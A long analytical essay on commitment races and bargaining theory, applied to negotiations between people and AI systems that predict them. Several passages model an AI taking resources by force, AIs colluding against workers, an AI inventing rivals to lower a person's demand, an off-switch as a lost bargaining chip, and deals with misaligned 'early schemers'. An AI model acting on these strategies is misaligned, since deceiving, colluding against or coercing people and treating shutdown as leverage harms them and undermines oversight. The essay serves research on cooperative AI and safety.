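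Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle these situations well, but was less confident that the first powerful AI systems would be rational in this sense. A developer might build one of the standard theories into a system, or the system might pick one up early in training. A system following such a theory would give in to a commitment that someone else had already made, and could then make harmful commitments before it learned to reason better.

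Wei Dai, who proposed an early version of updateless decision theory, doubted that a good solution exists even in principle. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a general theory. It seemed just as plausible to him that clever agents would all try to win the race, or would mix racing with cooperation. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he didn't know how to resolve the underlying problem and had only described properties that a solution should have.

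Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who works on conflict between AI systems, made a more specific objection in 2023. Committing to a fair share and resisting unfair demands works if nearly everyone does it, or if the other side chooses its demand in response to this policy. But an agent that refuses to adapt to others, for fear of exploitation, can't assume that they will adapt to it. The others may follow the same reasoning and commit to an unfair demand. Being updateless doesn't solve this, since two agents who ignore each other's demands again face a game of Chicken.

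DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to avoid most catastrophic conflict. Fair demands are safer than greedy ones because more kinds of agents will accept them. But an agent that is confident the other side will give in, or that doesn't mind conflict much, may think a greedy demand is worth the risk. So each side can have good reasons for its choices, given what it knows, and they can still end up in a conflict that leaves both worse off.

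His objection has less force when the proposer predicts well and the responder doesn't. A proposer who forecasts before choosing his offer adapts to the responder's policy, and a fair threshold works only if he does. But she can rely on this only if he hasn't already committed to an offer, and she can't check whether he has. She therefore faces the same uncertainty as the players who commit without seeing each other.

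### The claim that a superintelligence could avoid the race

An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, would not need to hurry. An agent could think for as long as it liked, provided it committed before simulating the other side closely enough to learn the other's commitment. Two such agents would each demand close to half, expecting the other to do the same.

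Their guesses might not match, so the post adds a rule that limits the losses from small mismatches. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share it had left for them. It then destroys a further half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51% of a pie, each ends up with 47%, but if both demand 60%, each ends up with 20%. Without the extra punishment, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting someone who asks for 30%, and still get the usual share from everyone else.

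The proposal works only if both sides can avoid learning about each other. A person who can't predict an AI does this automatically, but the AI would have to avoid predicting her while it decided. It might also need to convince her that it hadn't predicted her, or she would have reason to demand more than half. The author came to doubt that even a superintelligence could reliably avoid accidentally imagining another agent's choice, and at one point estimated a 75% chance that the solution works.

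A few days after publishing the post, the author found what might be a fatal flaw. Critics of the proposal imagine an agent that irrevocably commits to an ultimatum. Refusing its demands discourages other agents from making such commitments, but only if they take the refusal into account. So an agent with a policy of refusing could gain by giving in to anyone who had committed without knowing it would make this exception. The exception wouldn't encourage more agents to commit, but it would reward those that did so in ignorance, and the race could start again.

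The exception could matter to people who face a better predictor. A woman who refuses low offers out of anger, without thinking about how the AI will react, didn't become stubborn to exploit it. An AI with this exception would therefore meet her demand, if doing so left the AI better off than an impasse. The exception wouldn't cover a woman who became stubborn because she guessed that the AI makes such exceptions. Even an AI that could predict each woman's response to every offer might be unable to tell them apart, because both would refuse the same amounts.

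## Rejecting with a calibrated probability and other ways to limit the damage

A worker who refuses every offer below 50 out of 100 coins gets nothing if the employer has already fixed a lower wage or sincerely thinks 45 is fair. But if she gives in to avoid these losses, an employer who foresees this has no reason to offer 50. Yudkowsky suggested refusing low offers often enough that the employer gains nothing by making them, and accepting them the rest of the time to save part of the surplus.

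### How often to refuse

Suppose she considers an equal split fair. If the employer offers 40 coins, he keeps 60 when she accepts. If she accepted five times out of six, he would expect 50 coins, the same as from offering 50. She therefore accepts slightly less often, so he expects a little less from a low offer than from an equal split. In general, if he tries to keep *x* coins and *x* is more than 50, she accepts with a probability just under 50/*x*.

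The table shows one version of the rule, in which he loses 1 coin on average for every 10 coins he underpays her.

| Offer | She accepts | He expects | She expects | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 82% | 49 | 33 | 18 |
| 30 | 69% | 48 | 21 | 31 |
| 20 | 59% | 47 | 12 | 41 |
| 10 | 51% | 46 | 5 | 49 |

With a fixed threshold of 50, both would get nothing in every row after the first. An employer who forecasts her policy accurately offers 50 in either case, so the two policies differ only when he offers less. He might do that because he honestly disagrees about what is fair. If he thinks 55 is his fair share and offers 45, she accepts just under 91% of the time, so the rule destroys about 9% of the surplus on average, while the fixed threshold destroys all of it.

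The rule also makes it less risky to hold out against an employer who may not foresee it. A worker who would otherwise accept 10 coins gains from a fixed threshold of 50 only if the employer would foresee it more than 20% of the time. Under the rule, she still accepts an offer of 10 about 56% of the time, for an average of 5.6 coins, so she gains if he would foresee her policy more than 10% of the time.

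Real responders don't follow the rule closely. To make an equal split the proposer's best offer, they would have to accept a 40% offer less than 83% of the time and a 30% offer less than 71% of the time. In CORE Econ's figures, the American students accepted both offers more often than that, which is why proposers did best by offering them 30%. The Kenyan farmers refused offers of 20% and 30% much more often than the rule requires, but nearly all accepted 40%.

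### Wasting part of the surplus on purpose

The idea first appeared in a different form in Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), which proposes accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would in a fair one.

Suppose the employer thinks he deserves 55 coins and the worker thinks the employer deserves 50. They could agree that he gets 49, she gets 45, and they throw away the other 6. He still gains nothing by claiming more than 50, and she gets 45 instead of the 41 she would expect under random refusal. Refusing is more wasteful because it destroys her share along with his. But a responder who can only accept or refuse can't propose such a deal, so she has to randomize.

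In the discussion of the post, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each side the share that the other side considers fair for it. The employer would get 50 and the worker 45, with 5 coins left over. Neither can get more by becoming greedier, because each side's view determines only what the other receives. For the same reason, a player loses nothing by being stingy, and commenters pointed out that a spiteful player could leave the other with nothing. Under Yudkowsky's version, a player who claims too much loses a little, which gives even spiteful players a reason to be moderate.

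### Competing standards of fairness

Yudkowsky's post assumes that each party already has a "magical" way to determine the fair split. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later formal treatment, gives each player its own set of outcomes it regards as fair, so the players don't need to share a standard, though each still needs some way to arrive at one.

A commenter on the forum post *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* points out that the rule can enforce any standard, including a greedy one. A worker who thinks she deserves 80 coins can accept an offer of 50 just under 40% of the time, so the employer expects slightly less than the 20 he would keep by offering her 80. If he believes in equal splits and offers 50 anyway, they each expect about 20 coins and together lose about 60% of the surplus on average.

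Even two reasonable people can disagree by a lot. Suppose two firms can rent a machine for 100 hours, but only if they agree on how to divide the time. The proposer earns 1 coin per hour of use. The responder earns 3 coins per hour but can use at most 50 hours, and neither can pay the other. As in the earlier example where one party could use only 50 coins, Nash's solution divides the hours equally and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the proposer about two thirds. A third standard, Ehud Kalai's egalitarian solution, gives both firms equal gains.

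| Standard | Proposer's hours | Responder's hours | Proposer earns | Responder earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 67 | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| Egalitarian | 75 | 25 | 75 | 75 |

If the responder follows Nash and the proposer follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, she accepts his offer just under 75% of the time, so they lose about a quarter of the value on average. If he follows the egalitarian standard, they lose a third. With a fixed threshold of 50 hours, they would lose everything in both cases. They would lose nothing if their views were reversed, because he would then offer her more than she considered fair.

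To set the right probability, the responder also has to know what a deal is worth to the proposer. Suppose a worker thinks she produces 100 coins of value for her employer but really produces only 80. If he pays her 50, he keeps 30. If he offers 40 and she accepts 82% of the time, he expects to keep about 33 on average, so he makes the lower offer.

Refusing at random may not be enough if many workers compete for one job. If the employer can make the same offer to one worker after another at no cost, he can offer 40 until someone accepts, and he ends up with 60. Yudkowsky warns in his post that the other side's total payoff, including what it can get elsewhere, must be lower than under a fair deal. The employer would still have to offer 50 if every worker had a fixed threshold of 50.

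### Ways to exploit the rule

The rule costs an employer very little when he asks for more than his fair share, so he may keep asking, hoping she will change her mind about what is fair. Suppose they bargain ten times, and she will accept that he deserves 60 coins once he has claimed that much three times. Under the rule in the table, he loses about 3 coins in total over the first three rounds and then gains 10 in each of the other seven.

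If she never changes her mind, an honest disagreement of this size wastes about 18 coins in every round. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post disagreed about whether any willingness to adjust makes a responder exploitable. The answer probably depends on what persuades her. For example, she could revise her view when she gets reliable evidence about the employer's costs, but not when he merely insists.

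Lenient responders can also make the rule harder for others to use. If half of all workers always accept 40, the employer keeps 60 from each of them. The rest would have to accept 40 less than two thirds of the time to make it less profitable than offering 50. But if the employer can predict each worker separately, he can make each a different offer, so the lenient workers don't affect what the others get.

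An employer who predicts very well may be able to foresee the outcome of her random choice, not just the odds. Suppose she draws one random number that determines her answer to every possible offer. Half the time, the number would make her accept almost anything, and an employer who foresees this will offer almost nothing. If he always foresees the draw, she gets about 15 coins on average and he keeps about 85, whereas a fixed threshold of 50 would get her 50. She therefore needs a source of randomness that he can't predict, such as a die she rolls after he has made his offer, and she has to obey the result.

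The rule also can't influence a proposer who ignores incentives. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* imagines a "5%-Bot" that always offers 5 coins out of 100. A responder who follows the rule accepts about 53% of the time and gets 2.6 coins on average, about half what she would get by always accepting. But if she always accepted offers from simple machines, employers would have a reason to build such machines. Yudkowsky answers that she should apply the rule to a machine someone designed, but not to a natural feature of the world, such as a field with a poor harvest.

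### Commitments that depend on the other side's

The responder can adopt a policy of random refusal on their own. If both sides can make binding commitments, each can also make its commitment conditional on the other's.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can cooperate if the other program is identical and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, neither can gain by changing it. But even a tiny difference in the code makes both programs defect.

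A more robust program cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its choice. If two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. Each step has a 1% chance of ending the chain with cooperation, so the chain eventually ends and both cooperate.

These programs work because the prisoner's dilemma has an obvious cooperative outcome. When two parties divide a surplus, they may disagree about which division counts as cooperation. They could make their demands conditional, so that a party asks for 60 coins but backs down if the other side has committed to an incompatible demand. But this gives the other side a reason to demand 60 or more, so each party may prefer to make its demand unconditional.

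Another approach is to delay commitments. Suppose every commitment must go through a public register, which records when it arrived and makes it binding an hour later. Until then, either side can arrange to withdraw its commitment, but only the side that registered later can make its withdrawal depend on whether the other withdraws. Each side's final decision stays secret until the hour is up, because otherwise a party could reveal its decision early and in effect skip the delay.

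If the worker and the employer each register a demand for 80 coins within a few seconds of each other, the later one can withdraw if the other doesn't. They then split the coins 80 to 20 instead of losing them all. This reduces the risk of a clash but gives each side a reason to register first. The delay also works only if both sides use the register, since a party that can bind itself elsewhere can avoid it.

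Conitzer and Oesterheld also discuss disarmament in game theory, in which the parties take turns giving up options, each checking that the other has done so before continuing. For this to work, the steps must be ordered so that neither side can gain by stopping halfway.

### Making a clash less costly

The parties can agree to make incompatible demands less harmful instead of preventing them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained, and sometimes leaves at least one better off.

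*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example in which two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each has a commission that decides whether to claim it. If both send armies, they go to war and each loses 3. The countries agree to send only their leaders, and tell the commissions to treat a clash between the leaders as a war. The commissions face the same choices with the same consequences for themselves, so they should decide as they would have before. But whenever the countries would have gone to war, each now gains 1 instead of losing 3.

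The same approach can help in the race between equals, where each side either commits to 80 out of 100 coins or waits, and they clash 36% of the time. Suppose each side bargains through a negotiator, and the two sides agree that after a clash each will get 20 coins and the other 60 will go to charity. The sides still pay their negotiators as if a clash left nothing.

| Agreement | Each negotiator demands 80 | Each side expects |
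|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 32 |
| 20 each after a clash, negotiators paid as if they got 0 | 60% | 39 |
| 20 each after a clash, negotiators paid as if they got 20 | 100% | 20 |

The negotiators' pay matters because making a clash less harmful to them can encourage greedier demands. Suppose each negotiator gets 20 from a clash. Against an opponent who demands 80, a negotiator gets 20 by either demanding 80 or waiting. Against an opponent who waits, demanding 80 brings 80, while waiting brings 50. Demanding 80 is never worse than waiting, so both negotiators always demand it, and each side ends up worse off than without the agreement.

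The two sides don't need to agree on what would have happened otherwise. If both expect to win the race and get 80, neither will agree to an equal split, but both can still gain from making a clash less harmful. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows that such agreements are possible in more games if the parties can pay each other. In one example based on Chicken, every payoff moves halfway toward 5, so each driver's payoff from a crash rises from −9 to −2. In randomly generated games, allowing payments made safe improvements substantially more common.

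### Do both sides want to take part?

An agreement that helps both sides may still fail if one of them thinks it can do better by staying out. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study when each side would choose to join in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). In their model, players submit programs that read each other, and a program can offer to renegotiate if the players' demands clash.

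In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their users. The first slot is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own user's favorite, there is no meeting. With renegotiation, the assistants make the same demands but switch to the third slot if those demands conflict.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, players do at least as well if they are willing to renegotiate up to a certain point. At that point, each player gets as much as in the efficient outcome that is worst for them, which is 1 in the scheduling example, so neither does worse than by giving in completely.

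This guarantee is useless in a simple ultimatum game, where a side that gives up the whole surplus gets no more than it would from an impasse. It is more useful when a failed negotiation would leave that side worse off than giving in, as a war, a strike or a lawsuit might.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, set out the remaining problems in April 2026 (DiGiovanni, *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*). A party that joins an agreement may face tougher demands from others who have joined, or from those who stay out. The parties may disagree about which improvement to adopt, which recreates the original bargaining problem. AI systems or their developers may also make crude early commitments that rule out a safe improvement later.

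The agenda considers two versions of the requirement that joining should not make anyone greedier. The first requires a party to make the same demand whether or not the other side joins. The second requires it to make the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would stay out. An employer who always demands 80 because he expects a soft clash meets the first requirement but not the second, since without the agreement he would have demanded 80 only 60% of the time. DiGiovanni leaves open which version is necessary.

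### What the weaker predictor can check

Random refusal suits a responder who can't predict the proposer, because the proposer needs to know her policy but she doesn't need to know his. She needs a reasonable estimate of what the deal is worth to him and a random choice that he can't foresee. A public register also works without predictions if both sides trust it, although it favors whoever can act faster.

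Conditional programs are harder for her to use because she has to know what the employer's program will do. If he can read her program but she can't read his, he can check that she will cooperate, while she has to take his word that he will. But even letting both sides read each other's code can make aggressive commitments more credible as well as cooperative ones, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out.

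Safe Pareto improvements require even more verification. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the parties can read each other's code exactly, so each can check what the other would have demanded in other circumstances. In the example with negotiators, the employer could secretly pay his negotiator 20 after a clash while the worker keeps to the agreement. His negotiator would then always demand 80, while hers would still do so 60% of the time. He would expect 44 coins and she would expect 20, whereas each would expect 39 if both kept to the agreement.

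*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) builds safe Pareto improvements from commitments that are easier to check, because the parties can verify them afterward from what each of them did. For example, the worker could see whether she received her 20 coins after a clash, but not whether the employer would have demanded 80 without the agreement.

DiGiovanni's agenda suggests that surrogate goals might avoid this problem. An AI system with a surrogate goal cares about something new and otherwise unimportant, so that others threaten that instead of what its designer values. If the designer leaves all the bargaining to that system, the other side might only have to verify that the system's goals have changed. A person who can't read the system's code would still need someone she trusts to check this.

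## How much humans could keep against an AI that predicts them

A person who binds herself to refuse low offers can get at most what the other side would give up to get a deal. If the other side is an AI that could take what it wants by force, that may not be much.

### The limit set by force

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats war as a lottery that both sides pay to enter. Suppose an AI and a group of humans dispute 100 coins, and the winner of a fight takes them all. Each side's reservation value is its chance of winning times 100, minus its cost of fighting. A peaceful deal saves both sides' costs, so the surplus from the deal is the sum of those costs.

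Suppose an AI and a group of humans are dividing 100 coins, and either side can fight for all of them. The AI would win 85% of the time at a cost of 15 coins, so it would net 70 on average. The humans would win 15% of the time at a cost of 10, so they would net 5. That leaves 25 coins to bargain over. If the AI can predict that the humans will accept 5, it offers them 5. If the humans could commit perfectly to refusing anything less than their demand, they could get up to 30, which is their 5 plus the 25 open to bargaining.

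| Case | AI nets by force | Humans net by force | Most humans can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 70 | 5 | 30 |
| Fighting costs humans 5, not 10 | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| Fighting costs the AI 25, not 15 | 60 | 5 | 40 |
| AI wins 90% of the time, not 85% | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Fighting costs the AI 5 and humans 2 | 80 | 13 | 20 |

The most humans can get depends only on what the AI would net without them. Better shelters, for example, would raise the least they have to accept but not the most they can demand. The same limit applies even when no violence is involved. If an AI could earn 70 coins by replacing human workers with machines, it wouldn't pay the workers more than 30 out of 100.

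The last row shows what happens if both sides agree to limit the fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) doubts that AIs and humans could make such an agreement, because the usual limits on war protect civilians, cities and borders, and an AI may have none of these. If they did agree, humans who can't commit would gain, since the least they can be made to accept would rise from 5 to 13. Humans who can commit would lose, because the conflict they threaten would harm the AI less.

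Goldstein applies the model only to AIs with roughly human-level power and compares a far stronger AI to a person stepping on an ant-hill. If the two sides were dividing 100 and the AI would win a conflict 99% of the time but lose 1 by fighting, it would net 98 on average, so humans could get at most 2 by bargaining. Anything more would depend on what the AI wanted for them.

### Not knowing the limit

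An AI that predicts humans well knows what they will accept, but they may not know how much it would gain by fighting, after its costs. Suppose humans know that the AI would win 85% of the time, but know only that its cost of fighting is between 5 and 25. If they could see the cost, they could demand 30 on average. Without seeing it, the best demand they can commit to is 22.5, which the AI accepts seven times out of eight. Otherwise there is a conflict, so humans expect about 20 overall.

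This fits a result in Baliga and Sjöström's *Causes of War* (2024) that the best bargaining strategy may involve a calculated risk of war even if the parties can write and enforce any contract. Asking the AI how much it would lose by fighting wouldn't help much, because an AI that would lose 25 has a strong incentive to claim it would lose 5. Fearon considers this incentive to misrepresent essential to explaining war, since otherwise the two sides could tell each other what they know.

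Goldstein expects the problem to be unusually bad between humans and AIs. An AI's test scores don't translate into its chance of winning a war, humans and AIs have never fought one, and many people may assume that AIs will always be docile.

Even with full information, the two sides may fight if the balance of power is about to change. Suppose 100 coins are at stake this year and another 100 next year, and the winner of a conflict this year takes both. Humans have a 60% chance of winning now, and fighting would cost them 10 coins, so a conflict is worth 110 to them. By next year the AI will be strong enough to leave them only 2. Even if it gave them all 100 coins this year, they would end up with 102, so they prefer to fight. The AI would be willing to promise them 20 next year to avoid this, but it would have no reason to keep the promise. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in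 power cause several kinds of bargaining breakdown in this way.

Goldstein argues that AI development could produce such shifts, because capabilities sometimes jump and AIs may help improve themselves. Some concessions would also shift power. An AI that accepts an off-switch, for example, weakens its position in every later negotiation. He therefore recommends capping increases in AI capabilities and measuring them better. In the example with 100 coins, a cap would keep the humans' maximum from falling, and better measurement would let them find out what it is.

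### Two AIs and one person

A person may not need a commitment if more than one AI is bidding for her work. Suppose her contribution is worth 100 coins to one AI and 90 to another, and her reservation value is 20. Both AIs know all of this. If the first offers her 20, the second can offer 21, and so on until the second drops out at 90. The first AI hires her for about 90 and keeps 10. Knowing her reservation value doesn't help it, because it has to beat its rival's bid. Binding herself to refuse anything below 99 would get her only 9 more coins.

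If the AIs agree not to compete, she gets 20. The first AI could hire her at that wage and pay the second AI half of the 80 coins it gains, leaving each with 40. The first AI could instead keep all 80, but then the two would go back to competing and the first would earn only 10 a year. If a coin next year is worth at least 0.57 coins now to each AI, neither gains by breaking the agreement.

AIs might be able to sustain such agreements more easily than firms run by people, particularly if they can read each other's code. Goldstein suggests that they could also use online polls and digital banking to act together without a government of their own. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer showing that language models can collude. The models were sellers setting prices, but buyers of labor have the same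 reason to collude.

### One AI and ten people

Suppose one AI needs any three of ten people, whose reservation values are 10, 15, 20 and so on up to 55. If it can predict what each will accept, it hires the three with the lowest values for 45 in total. If the person with the lowest value binds herself to refuse less than 24, the AI will pay her 24. If she demands 26, it will hire the fourth person for 25 instead, so however firm she is, she can't get more than the AI would pay to replace her.

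The ten could do much better by refusing together. Suppose each has a reservation value of 20, and the AI earns 300 with three people and nothing with fewer. They agree that nobody will work for the AI unless it pays the three it hires a total of 290, and that all ten will share the gain. The three who work give up their reservation values, which total 60, so the gain is 230, or 23 for each of the ten. At least eight people have to refuse lower offers, since otherwise the AI can hire three who accept them.

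The AI can break this pact by approaching people one at a time with final offers. If the first seven refused, it would need all of the last three, and each of them could save the pact by refusing. The AI would have to offer each slightly more than 43 to cover her alternative and her share. This would cost about 130, still much less than paying 290. The first person therefore foresees that the pact will fail whether or not she refuses, and she accepts slightly more than 20. The second and third reason the same way, so the AI gets all three for little more than 60.

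Economists have studied this tactic in exclusive contracts. Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley showed in 1991 that an established firm can keep out a rival by getting enough customers to promise not to buy from it. The customers would all gain from the rival's entry, but one who expects the others to sign has nothing to lose by signing too. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston showed in 2000 that the firm can do this very cheaply if it approaches customers in sequence. An AI that could predict who was wavering could also choose the order in which to approach people.

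A penalty for leaving the pact helps only if it is large. If anyone who works for the AI on her own owes the others 30, the AI has to offer each of three people about 50, or 150 in total. That is still less than the 290 the pact demands, so the pact fails. The penalty has to reach about 77 before the AI would rather pay the 290.

Collective bargaining laws can protect a pact among workers even if it has no penalty for breaking it. In the United States, once a majority of workers choose a union, the employer generally has to negotiate with the union and can't make separate deals with the workers it represents. But an AI that can hire three people anywhere in the world may find them in countries without such a law. A joint refusal also can't raise the workers' total pay above what the AI would lose without them, so it achieves little if machines can do the same work.

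### Can humans commit at all?

*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a forum post from 2026, suggests that advanced AIs may be able to make credible commitments that people can't, perhaps by retraining themselves to have new goals or handing their negotiations to a successor. In one example, an AI commits to demanding everything if it can prove that the other side will eventually accept, and to accepting no less than half otherwise. The post considers only bargaining between AIs, but an AI that predicted people well enough could treat them the same way. A group of people who would give in would get nothing, a group bound to demand half would get half, and a group bound to demand 60% would end up in a conflict.

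People can bind themselves through institutions that are slow to change. A legislature could set a minimum share of AI profits for the public, and officials negotiating with an AI would then have no authority to accept less. But the legislature could usually repeal that law, and an AI that forecasts politics well would know whether legislators would repeal it once a conflict became likely. A constitutional rule or a treaty is harder to change, but it is also harder to adopt in time.

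Another option is to let an AI agent negotiate. Language models can handle a more complicated negotiation than a simple program with a fixed minimum, but without specific instructions they may accept very little. Araujo and Uhlig asked six of them to play both roles in the ultimatum game, with $10 to $10,000 at stake. Sometimes the model advised a person, and sometimes it played for itself, against either a person or another AI. Each combination had 50 runs. The table shows the averages.

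| Model | Share offered as proposer | Smallest share accepted as responder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini's threshold was close to zero in every case, so a person who let it decide would have a lower threshold than most people's own. The models' thresholds were also fairly easy to predict. For four of the six models, the amount at stake and the types of player explained more than half of the variation. A user can tell her agent to refuse anything below half, but she then depends on it to follow that instruction when the other side argues with it.

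### An AI that can change the threshold

A proposer who can predict a threshold may also be able to lower it. People accept low offers more readily when the proposer has no choice or when someone else is competing for the deal, so an AI might claim that its budget is fixed or mention other candidates, real or invented. Predicting an individual more accurately helps it choose what to tell her.

It can also change her alternatives. The seller in an earlier example has a dealer's offer of 60 for a machine worth 100 to the buyer. If the dealer expects a profit of only 2, the buyer can pay him 5 to withdraw. If the seller has no other use for the machine, she will then accept 1, and the buyer will have spent 6 in total instead of 60.

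A binding commitment made early enough defeats both tactics. If she has already bound herself to refuse less than 75, what the buyer tells her makes no difference, and he gains nothing by paying the dealer. But an AI might talk her out of committing. She could refuse to listen until she has committed, much as the agents in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* may close their information channels. Doing so could also make her miss good evidence about the most the AI can pay, and demand too much.

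### Deals made early

Humans have better prospects if they make a deal while the AI is still weak. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025), in *Making deals with early schemers*, propose paying misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with those their developers intended, to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. They expect an AI that could take over to refuse, but one without a reasonable chance of doing so might have no better option than to accept.

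Fearon's model gives the same result. An AI with a 3% chance of seizing all 100 coins, at a cost of 1, nets 2 on average by trying, so it would gain from a believable promise of 5. An AI that would net 70 by force would want more than 70. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the case for offering such deals to AIs that could try to seize power but might fail. Without a deal, they could only act uncooperatively.

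In these deals the AI reveals itself first and humans pay later, so humans have to make a credible promise. The AI's ability to predict them is useful here, because an AI that can see they will pay needs no contract. Parfit's driver similarly took only passengers who would keep their word. But the AI could also see if its developers would break their promise once it was no longer a threat. One proposed solution is an independent foundation that holds the money, so the AI doesn't have to trust its developers.

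The people who can make such deals may not be able to promise much. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* focuses on deals that a few developers, safety researchers or funders could start on their own, because its author thinks they may lack wider political support. A small group can promise its own money, but it can't bind a government to respect an AI's property ten years later.

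Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses deals that both sides would accept only while neither knows the outcome. Suppose humans and an AI are equally likely to end up in control of 100 coins. If both dislike risk, both would agree now that the winner will leave the loser 20. Once one side has won, it has no reason to sign. Forethought argues that waiting could therefore make some valuable deals impossible, though it acknowledges the widely held view that people should delay lasting agreements until they know more about the world and their own values.

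A better predictor would spoil this kind of deal. If the AI already has a good idea of who will win, it will sign when it expects to lose and find an excuse not to when it expects to win. Humans would then pay 20 when they win and receive nothing when they lose. Even if the AI signs in good faith, the deal still needs a way to make it pay after it has won.

### What current language models can show

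Research on language models offers some evidence about how AIs bargain, but it mostly measures how generous they are. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, GPT-5 mini came closest to the offers that standard theory predicts from a selfish proposer, but it wasn't good at forecasting people. If people refuse any offer below 25%, as the paper assumes, a human proposer who followed GPT-5 mini's advice when facing another human would lose about 92% of the possible earnings. No people took part, so the experiment couldn't test that assumption.

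*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compared ten models with human proposers from an earlier experiment with 916 participants in northeast India. The stakes ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and the models also faced a stake of 200,000. Each model answered 150 times in each condition.

The comparison with the dictator game, in which the other player can't refuse, is the most useful part for judging how well the models predict refusals. A proposer who is thinking about refusals should offer more in the ultimatum game, but only five of the ten models did. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in the dictator game, and in the ultimatum game it reasoned explicitly about how little it could offer without being refused. Even so, its most common offer was one rupee, which many people would turn down.

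Four of the models consistently offered more than the human proposers, two consistently offered less, and the other four varied with the stakes. The models generally offered more when told to decide as a human would, even though many were already more generous than people. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as a response to the wording, not as evidence that the models understood human behavior.

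*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether a machine can infer what others will accept. In the study, 216 people traded colored chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had private values between 10 cents and a dollar for the other colors. Groups of language models then played the same games, as did groups of Bayesian agents, programs that update probabilities as they learn.

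The Bayesian agents inferred each other's chip values from their answers to offers. For example, if a player refuses to give up a red chip for a green one, an agent concludes that the red chip is worth at least 50 cents to her. The Bayesian agents gained the most in every version of the game, although the others rejected many of their offers. GPT-4o did about as well as the human groups, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Both language models offered cautious trades, sometimes giving up to five chips for one, and others usually accepted.

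So inferring other players' values helps, at least when they answer honestly. The Bayesian agents assumed that all players accept any trade that makes them better off, which was true because the agents played only against each other. A person who refused good trades to mislead them would have made their estimates less accurate. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much people would lose to a predictor or how well they could defend themselves.

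Expecting another agent to cooperate is also different from being able to predict it. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) studies agents that influence each other without communicating. A commenter on this research note thinks it shows that some models are inclined to cooperate with agents that reason as they do. But others can exploit a model that merely assumes they will cooperate, and the commenter sees some evidence that GPT-5, the note's main example, is vulnerable to this. To collude without communicating, AIs would need to predict which of the others will cooperate.

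The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives several reasons not to draw conclusions about advanced AIs from simple games with current models. The models have probably seen these games in their training data, and small changes in wording can alter what they do. They may also notice that someone is testing them, and they don't yet pursue goals very consistently, so a generous offer may reflect poor strategy rather than good intentions. These studies all used models from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released much stronger ones.

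The Foundation recommends using many tasks to test separate abilities, such as how well an AI models others, how credibly it can commit and how easily others can exploit it. In one such test for bargaining with humans, an AI would forecast the lowest offer each person would accept, with real money at stake. Some people would know about the forecast and could bind themselves first, and the experimenters could then compare how much they kept with how much the others kept.
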